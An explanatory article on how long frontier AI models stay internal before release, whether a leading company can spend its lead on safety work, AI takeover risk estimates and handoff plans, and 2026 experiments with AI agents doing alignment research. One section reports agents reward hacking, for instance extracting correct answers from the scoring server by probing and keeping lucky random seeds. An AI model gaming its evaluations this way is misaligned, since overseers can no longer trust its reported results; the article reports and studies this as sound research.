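# Using new AI models for safety work before they are released

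## What happens between training a model and releasing it

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic (maker of the Claude models) and OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), often run a new model internally for weeks or months before the public can use it. One proposal is to use that time for safety work. The model could help with alignment research, which studies how to make a model pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. It could also help secure the company and fix vulnerable software elsewhere before attackers have equally good tools. How much a company can do in that time depends on how a model gets from training to release.

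### The stages

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, the collection combined public web text, private datasets and synthetic data from other models, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). A system card is the long report a developer publishes on a model's abilities, tests and known faults.

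Further training, called post-training, turns the text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic trains its models to follow a document it calls a constitution, which describes how it wants them to behave. During training, developers save copies of the model, called snapshots or checkpoints, which can differ considerably in ability. Some copies are "helpful-only" versions without safeguards, which testers use to find the limit of what the model can do.

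Testing overlaps with this training. Anthropic's staff tested Mythos Preview, and so did outside groups, including government bodies, which looked at hacking, weapons, manipulation and loss of control over the model. Early signs in training had suggested that the model was very capable, and Anthropic worried that it might damage the company's internal systems. Anthropic therefore first held a 24-hour review of the model's alignment before letting staff use it widely, which it had never done before.

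After the review, the developer deploys the model internally, meaning that its own staff and systems use the model regularly, beyond testing it. Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to its staff on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's tests showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic therefore decided to give it only to selected partners for defensive work, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

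In a limited release, selected outside organisations have access to a model but the public does not. The start date can be hard to determine. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) is dated 7 April, but by then many partners had been using the model for several weeks.

General release, the last stage, can also happen in steps. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) describes testing by internal and external red-teamers (people who try to make a model misbehave) and feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. Paying ChatGPT users then got the model on 23 April, and outside software developers a day later.

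### Interval, lead and gap

The pre-release interval is the time between a model's first use inside the company and its public release. The competitive lead is the time until a rival has a model of comparable ability. A developer can lengthen the interval by delaying release, but this does not lengthen its lead. The internal-public gap is the difference in ability between the best model inside a company and the best one the public can use. It grows when the developer improves its unreleased model and shrinks when any company releases a model better than those already public.

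Mythos Preview shows how far apart the three can be.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first internal use |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic opens an early Mythos Preview to its staff | 0 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the limited release | 42 |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | 58 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public | 105 |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends Fable 5 | 108 |
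| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | 127 |

The 105-day interval ends with the launch of Fable 5, the first public model of the same class as Mythos Preview, because Mythos Preview itself never had a general release. Anthropic describes Fable 5 as a new model, which shares its weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) with Mythos 5, a restricted model. The launch date is well sourced. Anthropic announced that Fable 5 was available everywhere that day, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported the launch on 9 June. Fable 5 was later suspended and then returned, but the dates of the suspension come from a weaker source, a software vendor's blog. Valletta Software's *Claude Fable 5 Is Back* (2026) attributes the suspension to a US export-control order that the government later lifted. Anthropic's launch page confirms the suspension and the return but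 gives no dates for them. If the interval is counted to Fable 5's return, when lasting public access began, it is 127 days.

The figure for the lead comes from one test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates models, built a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimates would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 also finished it in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 was released 58 days after Anthropic first used Mythos Preview internally.

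The 58-day figure could be too high or too low. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 before releasing it, so a rival had a comparable model on this test in less than 58 days. Ten attempts is also a very small sample, and three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The figure could be too low because AISI first tested an early version of Mythos Preview. A newer checkpoint finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and in 3 of 10 it completed a second simulated attack that no model had solved before.

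Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) supports the longer reading. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. The version of Mythos Preview that partners received in April was about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend, and GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead. At the trend's pace, OpenAI would have needed another four or five months to catch up. These estimates are very uncertain (3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview, 1 to 5 for GPT-5.5), and the index mostly measures skill at exploiting known flaws. Epoch AI found it much less clear that Mythos Preview was far ahead at discovering flaws, because older models were already good at that. A company can therefore be months ahead in one skill and barely ahead in a related one.

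AISI's simulated attack also gives a rough measure of the gap between Mythos Preview and public models. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in the test, was already public and averaged 16. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 then closed much of the gap without any decision by Anthropic.

The release of Fable 5 did not close the gap in every field. Fable 5 comes with classifiers, separate AI systems that check for risky requests and send questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic reports that more than 95% of sessions never trigger them. But it also says the classifiers stop Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks, so the public still had much less hacking capability than Anthropic and its partners.

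### Whether intervals are getting longer

An older example is GPT-4, which OpenAI finished pretraining in August 2022, by the usual estimate, and released about seven months later, in March 2023. Those seven months are not directly comparable to the 105 days in the Mythos case, because they also include post-training and some testing, which normally come before staff use a model widely.

Some people who follow the companies have warned of a trend towards long periods of internal-only use. Others who looked at the record up to early 2025 thought these periods were stable or getting shorter, but they had little evidence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier. Two releases had that name, and he did not specify which he meant. Depending on how his remark is read, the model spent two to nine months inside the company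 before release.

The events of 2026 have not settled the matter. Mythos Preview is a clear case of a long wait, but Anthropic treated it as an exception. The suspension of Fable 5 came from a government, so it does not reflect a company's own schedule. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that GPT-5.5 appeared six weeks after GPT-5.4. Frequent releases do not prove that the interval between training and release is short, because a company can have several unreleased models at once and keep each of them internal for months. But they do make it harder to hold any one model back for long, since its successor soon makes it obsolete.

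### How the gap can grow while the interval stays the same

Suppose that the public always gets a model a fixed time after the company does, and that ability grows at a steady exponential rate. Let *I* be the interval and *T* the time in which ability doubles. The ratio between the ability inside and the ability outside is then

$$G = 2^{I/T}$$

Halving the doubling time has the same effect on *G* as doubling the interval.

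AISI measures the length of the hacking tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. If a company's model is 105 days (about 3.45 months) ahead of the public's, it can handle tasks about 1.35 times as long with a doubling time of 8 months, and about 1.66 times as long with 4.7 months. With a hypothetical doubling time of 2 months, the ratio would be 3.3.

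Even with a constant doubling time, the difference in hours between the tasks the company's model and the public's model can handle keeps growing. If the public's model can handle one-hour tasks and the ratio is 1.66, the company's model can handle tasks about 40 minutes longer. One doubling later, the public's model can handle two-hour tasks, and the difference is about 80 minutes.

The formula is only a rough guide. AISI calls the exponential curve an imperfect model. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both landed well above the 4.7-month trend, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new one. Its test suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, so the newest models are close to the limit of what it can measure. Progress also comes in jumps, some of them during the interval before release. AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview in separate rounds, when the public could not use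 the model, and the newer one completed 6 in 10 attacks, compared with 3 in 10 for the older one.

The doubling time could also shorten if the company uses the internal model to speed up its own research. Anthropic looked for this effect and did not find it. Mythos Preview's gains were above the company's earlier trend, but Anthropic attributed them to other causes, though with less confidence than for any prior model. In June 2026 it reported that Mythos 5 had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of Anthropic's progress either. If the effect does appear, the gap between a company's internal models and those available to the public will widen even if its release schedule stays the same.

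### Four combinations of release and development speed

Delaying a release and slowing development are separate decisions with different downsides. A company can keep a finished model private while it trains the next one at full speed, or release the finished model and take longer to develop the next.

| | Full-speed development | Slower development |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt release** | Neither revenue nor lead, directly | Lead |
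| **Delayed release** | Revenue | Revenue and lead |

AI companies ordinarily release a new model promptly and continue development at full speed. This leaves little time for safety work beyond testing. It also indirectly reduces the company's lead, because rivals can use the public model in their own research or train their models on its answers (a practice called distillation). Anthropic tries to limit this with Fable 5, using some classifiers to target distillation and others to block help with building frontier models, such as help with the infrastructure for large training runs.

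Anthropic delayed the general release of Mythos Preview without announcing any slowdown in development. It gave up the income from general sales, although partners were to pay for access once they had used their free credits, worth up to $100 million. The delay protected Anthropic's lead because rivals could not study or copy a model they could not use, but it also let the gap between Anthropic's released and unreleased models widen.

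*Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from mid-2026 on the blog AI Futures Notes, argues that a developer should not delay release unless it also slows development and internal use. The argument concerns models that can do AI research on their own. Such a model helps build its successor, and its goals, good or bad, shape the successor's goals. By the time a dangerous successor is due for release, the decisive mistake has already happened inside the company, where checks on public release cannot prevent it. A wide gap between internal and public models also leaves the public and governments with an outdated picture of what AI can do. The post rejects limited release as a substitute because it misses most of the benefits of public release.

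The main objection to early release is that outsiders could misuse the model, which was Anthropic's own reason for holding Mythos Preview back. The post concedes that delay probably reduces this risk in the short term, but it rates the catastrophic risk from models at that level as quite low and tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview soon after training. Epoch AI's evidence weighs somewhat against that conclusion. Epoch expects that wide access to the model's hacking skills would force software makers to patch flaws much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks. Such attacks could do serious harm without causing a global catastrophe, so both judgements can be right, and the choice depends on how much weight one gives to ordinary damage now against loss of control later.

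If a company develops models more slowly but still releases them promptly, the gap between training and release stays small. The company loses some of its lead over rivals but keeps its revenue, at least until a rival's better model draws customers away. Deliberately slowing down to do safety work before rivals catch up is called spending the lead, and the size of the lead limits how much a company can slow down. If Mythos Preview's lead was really 58 days, a company that slowed by more than two months would have fallen behind.

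A company that delays release and slows development loses revenue and some of its lead, so this is the hardest choice to sustain under competition, but it is the only form of delay that *Beware delaying public deployment* supports. For models close to automating AI research, the post even suggests releasing them to the public before using them for that research inside the company. It acknowledges that internal use may help a developer judge a model's alignment, but favors trying the model first in lower-stakes settings. The company would then have no private period in which to use such a model for alignment research.

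## The argument for spending a lead on safety work

A developer that worries about where AI is heading has a reason not to stop on its own, because less careful rivals would carry on and reach the same point a little later. Several writers have proposed that a developer with a lead should instead use the time to make the next, more capable models safer. Their argument has four premises.

1. A developer that takes safety seriously has a competitive lead.
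2. Its newest model makes safety work go faster.
3. The developer can finish enough of that work before a rival catches up.
4. The developer will use the results, and ideally its rivals will too.

If all four hold, the developer can lower the risk of a catastrophe by giving up some or all of its lead. The argument could still hold if the speed-up from AI were small, because researchers get something done in two months even without AI. But the leads are short, so they aren't worth much without a large speed-up.

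### Karnofsky's hypothetical company

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, developed an early version of the argument in 2022 across two posts, *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* and *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis*. He uses "nearcast" to mean answering questions about powerful AI on the assumption that it arrives soon, in a world otherwise much like today's. Both posts follow a fictional company called Magma, which has good reason to think that it can build transformative AI within a year. Transformative AI here means AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

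Karnofsky gives Magma a lead of more than six months but less than two years. During that time, there is little chance that anyone else will deploy systems comparable to Magma's first transformative ones. The project and the period in which it matters can last longer, because Magma keeps trying to stay ahead.

Magma's own systems could cause a catastrophe, but if Magma waits, somebody else could deploy dangerous systems instead, which Karnofsky calls "inaction risk". A later post, *Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky 2022), compares the situation to a race in which every player wants to be in front and anyone who moves too fast may set off a mine.

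Until Magma has AI it can trust, Karnofsky wants it to work on alignment and security, produce safety findings anyone can use, and make deals with other AI companies. The deals could go as far as mergers. A rival that owned shares in Magma would gain from Magma's success and have less reason to race. Once Magma has AI that is powerful and trustworthy, it uses that AI to help develop still more advanced systems, which increases the advantage of careful companies over careless ones.

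In 2023 Karnofsky wrote that a company with a lead of several months could put its money, best people and AI systems into safety research and publish the results. If the research failed, the company could at least produce strong demonstrations of the danger. Karnofsky disclosed a conflict of interest: his wife, a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, owned substantial shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He also called supporting an AI company the trickiest of the measures he proposed, and the one with the most potential for harm.

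One reader replied that every company would believe it was the careful one and use that belief to justify racing. The reader also doubted that a company would know when to stop and turn to safety. Karnofsky accepted the concern. He answered that people who think constantly about the risks ought to be able to choose the moment sensibly, but that in practice a pause will need a lot of preparation.

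### Greenblatt's plans

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, sorted possible futures by political will in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). Political will here means how much governments and companies are prepared to give up to reduce the danger, and more of it allows more time. For each plan, he gave a numerical estimate of the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems with goals of their own take control away from people.

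| Plan | Who acts | Lead time for safety work | Risk of AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, under a strong international agreement | About 10 years | 7% |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead | 1 to 3 years | Between A and D |
| C | A leading company, which spends its own lead | 2 to 9 months | Between A and D |
| D | A small team inside a company that does not slow down | Almost none | About 45% |
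| E | Hardly anyone | None | 75% |

The figure for Plan D appears in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 post by the head of the think tank CeSIA, who thinks Plan D roughly describes today's world. In Plan D, perhaps ten people inside each company try to put safety measures in place, with a limited share of the company's computing power. They too would use AI models for research. Plan C adds leadership willing to slow down to give the research time to succeed.

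These percentages are one person's judgement, and he has since changed one of them. According to the CeSIA post, Greenblatt now puts the risk at about 19% under Plan A and still at about 45% under Plan D. Moving from Plan D to Plan A would therefore cut the estimated risk by 58%, or 26 percentage points, down from 84% under his earlier estimates. If Plan C still lies between the two, a single company's lead would achieve only part of that reduction.

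Greenblatt concluded that people should put most of their effort into Plans C and D, which makes the staff and leaders of AI companies especially important. The head of CeSIA objects that this treats political will as fixed, when campaigning could raise it. CeSIA does that kind of campaigning, as the post says. The objection matters to the argument for spending a lead because a government could give a company far more time than the company can give itself.

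Greenblatt also helped write *AI 2040* (2026), the AI Futures Project's detailed version of Plan A. In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* recommends this course rather than predicting it. A supplementary alignment roadmap by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen covers the less favorable Plan C, in which a company has only its own lead to work with.

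### Whether a careful developer is ahead

Greenblatt and Larsen assume that a responsible company leads by 1 to 12 months. They assume its leaders will make large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months, but are still inclined to press on and would accept a large risk of takeover to improve their chances of winning. This makes the assumption milder than it first looks and closer to how a real company might behave.

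Anthropic's lead with Mythos Preview falls inside this range, whether it was 58 days or the four or five months that Epoch AI's index implies. Both figures come from hacking tests, and the company's lead in research could have been different. Neither figure was available until the rival's model came out. A company that wants to use its lead for safety work has to estimate it beforehand, without knowing what its rivals are running privately. If it plans for a four-month lead and the lead lasts two months, a rival will catch up halfway through the work.

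Whether the leader is careful depends on whether it is compared with its rivals or with the best practices already in use. The CeSIA post cites SaferAI's ratings of AI companies' risk management, in which Anthropic scored highest, at 35%. A company that adopted every good practice already in use somewhere in the industry would score 59%. Karnofsky adds that any company is likely to be biased towards thinking the world is better off if it acts first.

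The AI Futures Project does not want a single leader if Plan A is possible. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* includes among Plan A's principles letting companies in several countries reach similar levels of ability, so that no project builds an overwhelming lead. Greenblatt, who contributed to both documents, sees a careful company's lead as something to use if governments fail to agree.

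### How much work fits into a lead

Experiments on automated alignment research are starting to measure how much AI speeds up safety work. An invented example shows how much extra work a given speed-up would allow. Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers and a two-month lead. Without AI, they would do 200 researcher-months of work in that time. If AI made all of their work 1.5 times as fast, they would do the equivalent of 300 researcher-months, or 800 if it made the work 4 times as fast.

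Some of the work will not go faster. An experiment may need a fixed number of days on a limited supply of chips, and people have to understand a result before they rely on it. Suppose that 30% of the work takes as long as before and AI speeds up the other 70% by a factor *u*. A task that used to take one day now takes 0.3 + 0.7/*u* days, so the effective speed-up is

$$S = \frac{1}{0.3 + 0.7/u}$$

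Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law.

| Speed-up from AI (*u*) | Researcher-months if all work speeds up | Researcher-months if 30% does not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 200 |
| 1.5 | 300 | 261 |
| 4 | 800 | 421 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 667 |

At a speed-up of 1.5, the bottleneck makes little difference. At 4, it removes almost half of the total, and the company would need a lead of 3.8 months instead of two to reach the 800 researcher-months given by the simple calculation. A two-month lead can't yield more than 667 researcher-months, however good the model is.

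The same correction applies to a more hopeful estimate. *Planning for extreme AI risks* (2025), another plan for a company called Magma, gives the example of AI that makes safety research 10 times as fast for 8 months, which it counts as about 6 years of research. If 30% of the work could not go faster, the overall speed-up would be about 2.7 times, and the 8 months would produce less than two years of research.

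Shrinking the fixed part can therefore raise output more than increasing the speed-up. With a speed-up of 4, halving the fixed part from 30% to 15% raises the company's output from 421 to 552 researcher-months, while doubling the speed-up to 8 raises it only to 516. This supports the recommendation in *Planning for extreme AI risks* that a company spend most of its early safety resources on preparation, including preparing to get research out of AI. The paper predicts that companies suddenly given powerful AI assistance would waste much of it, because very few people have thought hard about how to evaluate safety.

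The example's simplifications cause errors in both directions. Researchers who start something else while an experiment runs will lose less time than the formula implies. But the example counts every researcher-month as equally useful, and AI may mostly speed up work that was already easy.

### Whether the work can be finished in time

Karnofsky expects a series of alignment problems, one for each level of ability, rather than a single moment when somebody solves alignment. For each system, he expects measures that make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible. On this view, a company can use its lead to make the next system safer, but it cannot finish the work in that time. It then faces the same question again, perhaps with no lead left.

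Plan C has the narrower target of reaching a handoff, the point at which the company lets AI systems run further AI development and safety work with little human direction. *Planning for extreme AI risks* explains that this might be enough because Magma only needs an AI researcher that would complete the job of making superhuman AI safe as well as Magma's own staff could. That AI must be at least as trustworthy as the human developers and the institutions that hold them to account, and at least as capable in the ways that matter for safety, including foreseeing how its work will affect society.

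This target is smaller, but the company has to judge under time pressure whether it has reached it, and the AI may be better than the company's staff at much of the relevant work. A mistake would be hard to undo because the AI would go on to build its successors. Greenblatt's Plan C aims for a quick handoff and accepts that it may be "janky", meaning improvised and unreliable.

Greenblatt and Larsen also want the company to save some of its lead for after the handoff, so that the AI systems don't have to develop their successors with rivals close behind. If the invented company saved half a month of its two-month lead, its 421 researcher-months would fall to about 316.

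Rivals may also catch up sooner than the lead suggests. A six-month lead usually means that a rival would need six months to catch up at its present speed. If its own AI doubles the speed of its research, the rival needs only three months. A rival's weaker models should help it less than the leader's models help the leader, but the rival can also buy access to other companies' public models.

Greenblatt and Larsen suggest that a company try to lengthen its lead by using AI to develop ways for countries to check that others are keeping an agreement, and to show governments the dangers. Either could turn a Plan C situation into Plan B or even Plan A. They also suggest weapons research, which they call dangerous because of the weapons themselves and because AI systems might take control of them. If this research started an arms race, the harm would outweigh the benefit of a few extra months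 of safety work.

### Who would use the results

A company could produce good safety research and then ignore it. The head of CeSIA thinks that companies already leave many known measures unused. For example, Anthropic has acknowledged accidentally training its models, more than once, on how their written reasoning looked. Researchers read that reasoning to catch bad behaviour, and such training can teach a model to make its reasoning look harmless. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, once thought that preventing misalignment would take deep new insights. The CeSIA post quotes his newer view that about 40 known measures, none of them very hard, would probably remove much of the problem. He has also become much more pessimistic about how many of them companies will have the time or willingness to adopt.

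If Shlegeris is right, two extra months help mainly by giving staff time to carry out safety measures they already know about. The lead would then be useful even if AI proved poor at original research. But a company that ignores known measures in ordinary times may also ignore them during a pause.

Getting rivals to use the results is harder. Greenblatt and Larsen expect competitors to use a method of aligning AI if it adds little expense or delay, in which case the world may end up with many aligned systems from different developers. If the method makes a model much slower or more expensive, they expect companies that are racing hard to leave it out. Even inexpensive methods spread slowly. More than a year after Anthropic published a way of training classifiers that block harmful requests, nobody had turned it into a package that other companies could simply install. Small safety teams at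 several companies may each be repeating the same work.

Sharing can also do harm because, as Karnofsky points out, knowledge of how to avoid misaligned AI overlaps with knowledge of how to build powerful AI. He would let Magma share such knowledge case by case, giving more to companies that have shown they are cautious. Competitors would have good reason to distrust Magma's judgment of who is cautious, and Karnofsky proposes a neutral international body that could help. No such body exists, so for now a leader would have to choose between publishing a finding for everyone and keeping it to itself.

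### When to slow down

A company can spend its lead only once. If it keeps developing at full speed, the lead lasts, and the company can use it later with a better model. In the invented example, with a 30% bottleneck, two months produce 261 researcher-months of work at a speed-up of 1.5 and 421 at a speed-up of 4. Waiting for the better model produces more work as long as the lead stays above about 1.24 months, the time the faster researchers would need to produce 261 researcher-months.

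This is the basic logic of the Plan C roadmap, although Greenblatt and Larsen do not use these numbers. They divide the period into four phases. In the first, the company prepares, until AI makes the people who do AI research and development about three times as productive. In the second, the company continues development, reduces the most urgent risks and tries to get as much useful safety work as possible from its models.

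The third phase is the pause, in which the company stops making its models generally more capable and spends most of its lead. By default, it begins when AI is just capable enough that a handoff could work if the AI were also trustworthy. Such an AI could automate AI research and ongoing technical safety work, perhaps after some narrow improvements. It does not need to be aligned when the pause begins, because the company uses the pause to align it. The fourth phase begins with the handoff.

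Greenblatt and Larsen give two reasons to wait this long. Better models speed up safety work more, and researchers can study systems closer to the ones they are worried about. They choose not to wait longer because they expect human understanding to become the limit. People would have to follow the AI's research well enough to know that it was right, and a more capable AI would have to wait for them. The plan also depends on development up to this level being much less dangerous than going beyond it, because a company that lost control of its models before the pause would never get to use its lead.

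*Planning for extreme AI risks* gives similar advice for the early period. It says Magma should develop at close to full speed until AI makes AI research more than three times as fast, and should not let safety work slow it by more than about 5%. The post acknowledges that this strategy sounds reckless, but argues that slowing down does more harm than good while models are still weak. It gives no firm rule for what to do once AI research passes that threshold.

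Greenblatt and Larsen describe several conditions under which the company should slow down earlier. If its lead is unusually large, it can pause once before the threshold and again at it. It should also slow down earlier if it loses confidence that it could control smarter models, although in Plan C Greenblatt and Larsen would usually accept some of that risk to have more time later. They also discuss a company with poor security, whose Chinese competitors advance mostly by stealing its work. Slowing down would slow those competitors too, so the company would lose little of its lead and could keep to the pace that China would manage alone.

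The company should slow down later, and develop beyond the threshold, if smarter AI would speed up its safety research and its staff could still check the results. The same applies if it had strong evidence that more capable models would not be scheming (behaving well while secretly pursuing other goals). It might also need more capable models for some aim other than a handoff. In Plan D, the safety team may be unable to stop the company and may have to do its work on whatever models the company builds.

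The roadmap calls itself a very rough draft and says that takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even if a company follows it. That is more pessimistic than Greenblatt's 2025 figures, which gave slightly better than even odds of avoiding takeover even under Plan D, unless "most likely" means only more likely than any other single outcome. The roadmap recommends the plan on the grounds that a company with so little time has nothing much better to do with it.

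They also think companies will probably develop too quickly past the point where they should pause, and will put off a deliberate handoff because their staff want to stay involved. The handoff would then happen anyway, when people become too slow to follow what their AI systems are doing. Such a company could have had a lead of several months and spent none of it on safety.

### Letting rivals overtake

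A company could instead stop making its models more capable and accept that others will pass it. Greenblatt and Larsen call this "self-immolation". The company would put all its resources into safety and into preparing for a handoff, and give its results to whichever developer ends up making one. Its time for safety work would no longer depend on its lead. In the invented example, each month after the rival passed it would add about 211 researcher-months at a speed-up of 4, for as long as the company could pay its researchers and its research stayed relevant to the newer models.

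Governments might also listen more closely to a company that had given up first place, since one that says AI is dangerous while racing to build it is easy to dismiss. But the research itself would be valuable only if other developers used it, and Greenblatt and Larsen think it plausible that rivals would fail to apply the methods well. They add that a company's leaders should be suspicious of this objection, because it suits them. They think a chief executive is very unlikely to approve the option, but they find it plausible that people will look back on it as the obviously right thing to have done.

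*Planning for extreme AI risks* suggests that whether a company stays in the race should depend mainly on its position. A leading company may gain a lot by staying, while one that has fallen behind has less to lose by leaving. One reader of the post argued that, instead of closing, a company that has fallen behind should spend everything it has left on safety research and lobbying for regulation, which could greatly increase total spending on safety.

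## Using new models for alignment research

The case for spending a lead on safety work depends heavily on how much a new model speeds up that work. In 2026 several teams tested this by giving research problems to AI agents, models that run code, use tools and work for hours or days without step-by-step instructions. The agents did very well when a computer could score their answers and poorly when only an expert could judge them.

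### Anthropic's April experiment

On 14 April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The weak model stands in for people in a future where they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

The researchers measured success by the "performance gap recovered" (PGR). Let *W* be the weak teacher's score on a test, and *C* the score that the strong model reaches if it learns from correct answers. If the strong model scores *S* after learning from the weak teacher instead, then

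$$\text{PGR} = \frac{S - W}{C - W}$$

A PGR of 0 means the strong model is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if it had been trained on the correct answers. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a strong model that scores 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small models that anyone can download, a teacher with half a billion weights and a student with 4 billion. The main task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked on the same problem for five days. They reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

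Each agent had its own workspace and no access to the correct answers. It could send predictions to a server, which returned a PGR, and it could share findings and code with the other eight. The researchers gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human result. They also did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, because they could no longer try a small experiment before committing to a large one.

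Most of the methods they found were simple. One was to train the strong model first on the examples where the teacher was most confident, then on all of them at a lower learning rate (PGR 0.68). A stranger one was to measure how well each of the teacher's labels fitted the strong model's internal representation of the data, and discard the half that fitted worst (PGR 0.75).

The difference between 0.23 and 0.97 overstates the agents' advantage over people. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours on the problem, while the agents spent 800. The researchers also tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect let the agents practice on the test, so some of the 0.97 probably comes from fitting that particular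 test.

They therefore tried two of the agents' methods on other tasks, judging whether solutions to maths and coding problems were correct. The best method reached 0.94 on maths but 0.47 on coding, which was still about double the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on maths and made performance worse on coding. It relied on the strong model's unaided guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

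The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's real training systems. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the experiment, describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues report that the method tested was a different one, with a PGR of 0.78. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the 0.97 method would work on a production model. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of reading out the larger model's own preferences was too crude, and they tried no other.

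### How the agents cheated

The agents also tried reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting how a task is graded instead of doing what was wanted. On maths problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and chose that answer. On coding problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked.

Some agents extracted the correct answers from the scoring server. Each question had two possible answers, so an agent could change one answer at a time and see whether the score went up or down. Other agents trained the same method many times with different random starting values and kept the luckiest result.

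Anthropic detected and disqualified the cheating entries, but none of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Cheating was also unusually easy to police in this setting, because the researchers had one number to protect and already knew the right answers.

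### Correcting known faults

Other researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme have automated a more ordinary kind of alignment work, in which a developer finds a fault in a model and trains it away. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that starts from a single example of bad behaviour. The agent guesses what other requests would trigger the behaviour, writes harmful requests and harmless lookalikes, and trains the model on a mixture of these and general material, adjusting the mixture after each round.

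On a model with 7 billion weights, A3 reduced sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 68% to 42% on an outside benchmark, with no clear loss on two tests of general ability. On a similar-sized model from another family, sycophancy fell by only about 2 percentage points. That model lost its general skills so easily during training that the agent used 85% of the training mixture to preserve them.

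In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried this on ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards). For each failure, they chose an open model of roughly 2 to 7 billion weights with plenty of room for improvement. Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents then worked on the failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent proposed a method, wrote a short paper describing it, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, and another copy of Opus 4.8 checked their code before each run.

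Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each one, the researchers calculated the share *c* of the distance between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method had closed. They then combined the shares with a geometric mean:

$$M = (c_1 \times c_2 \times \dots \times c_n)^{1/n}$$

A method that closes 80% of the distance on two benchmarks and 10% on a third has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. If it makes no progress on any one of the benchmarks, it scores zero. The agents therefore had little to gain from fitting a single benchmark.

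By this measure, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the distance, depending on the failure. Agents can also game benchmarks as a group, so Chen and colleagues added a test that the agents never saw. The top method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model on this test. They then ran Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and a judge model scores the replies. The methods reduced the bad behaviour in almost every comparison, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

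The study's claim that the methods preserved general ability is weaker than it sounds. A method failed the ability check only if the loss was too large to be chance, and because the tests were small, that meant a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten failures, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. A company would want to know about such a drop before using the method in a product. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements would survive the extensive further training that commercial models go through.

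### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had published on one of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours to write a proposal, which the team then carried out. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on each of them the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea.

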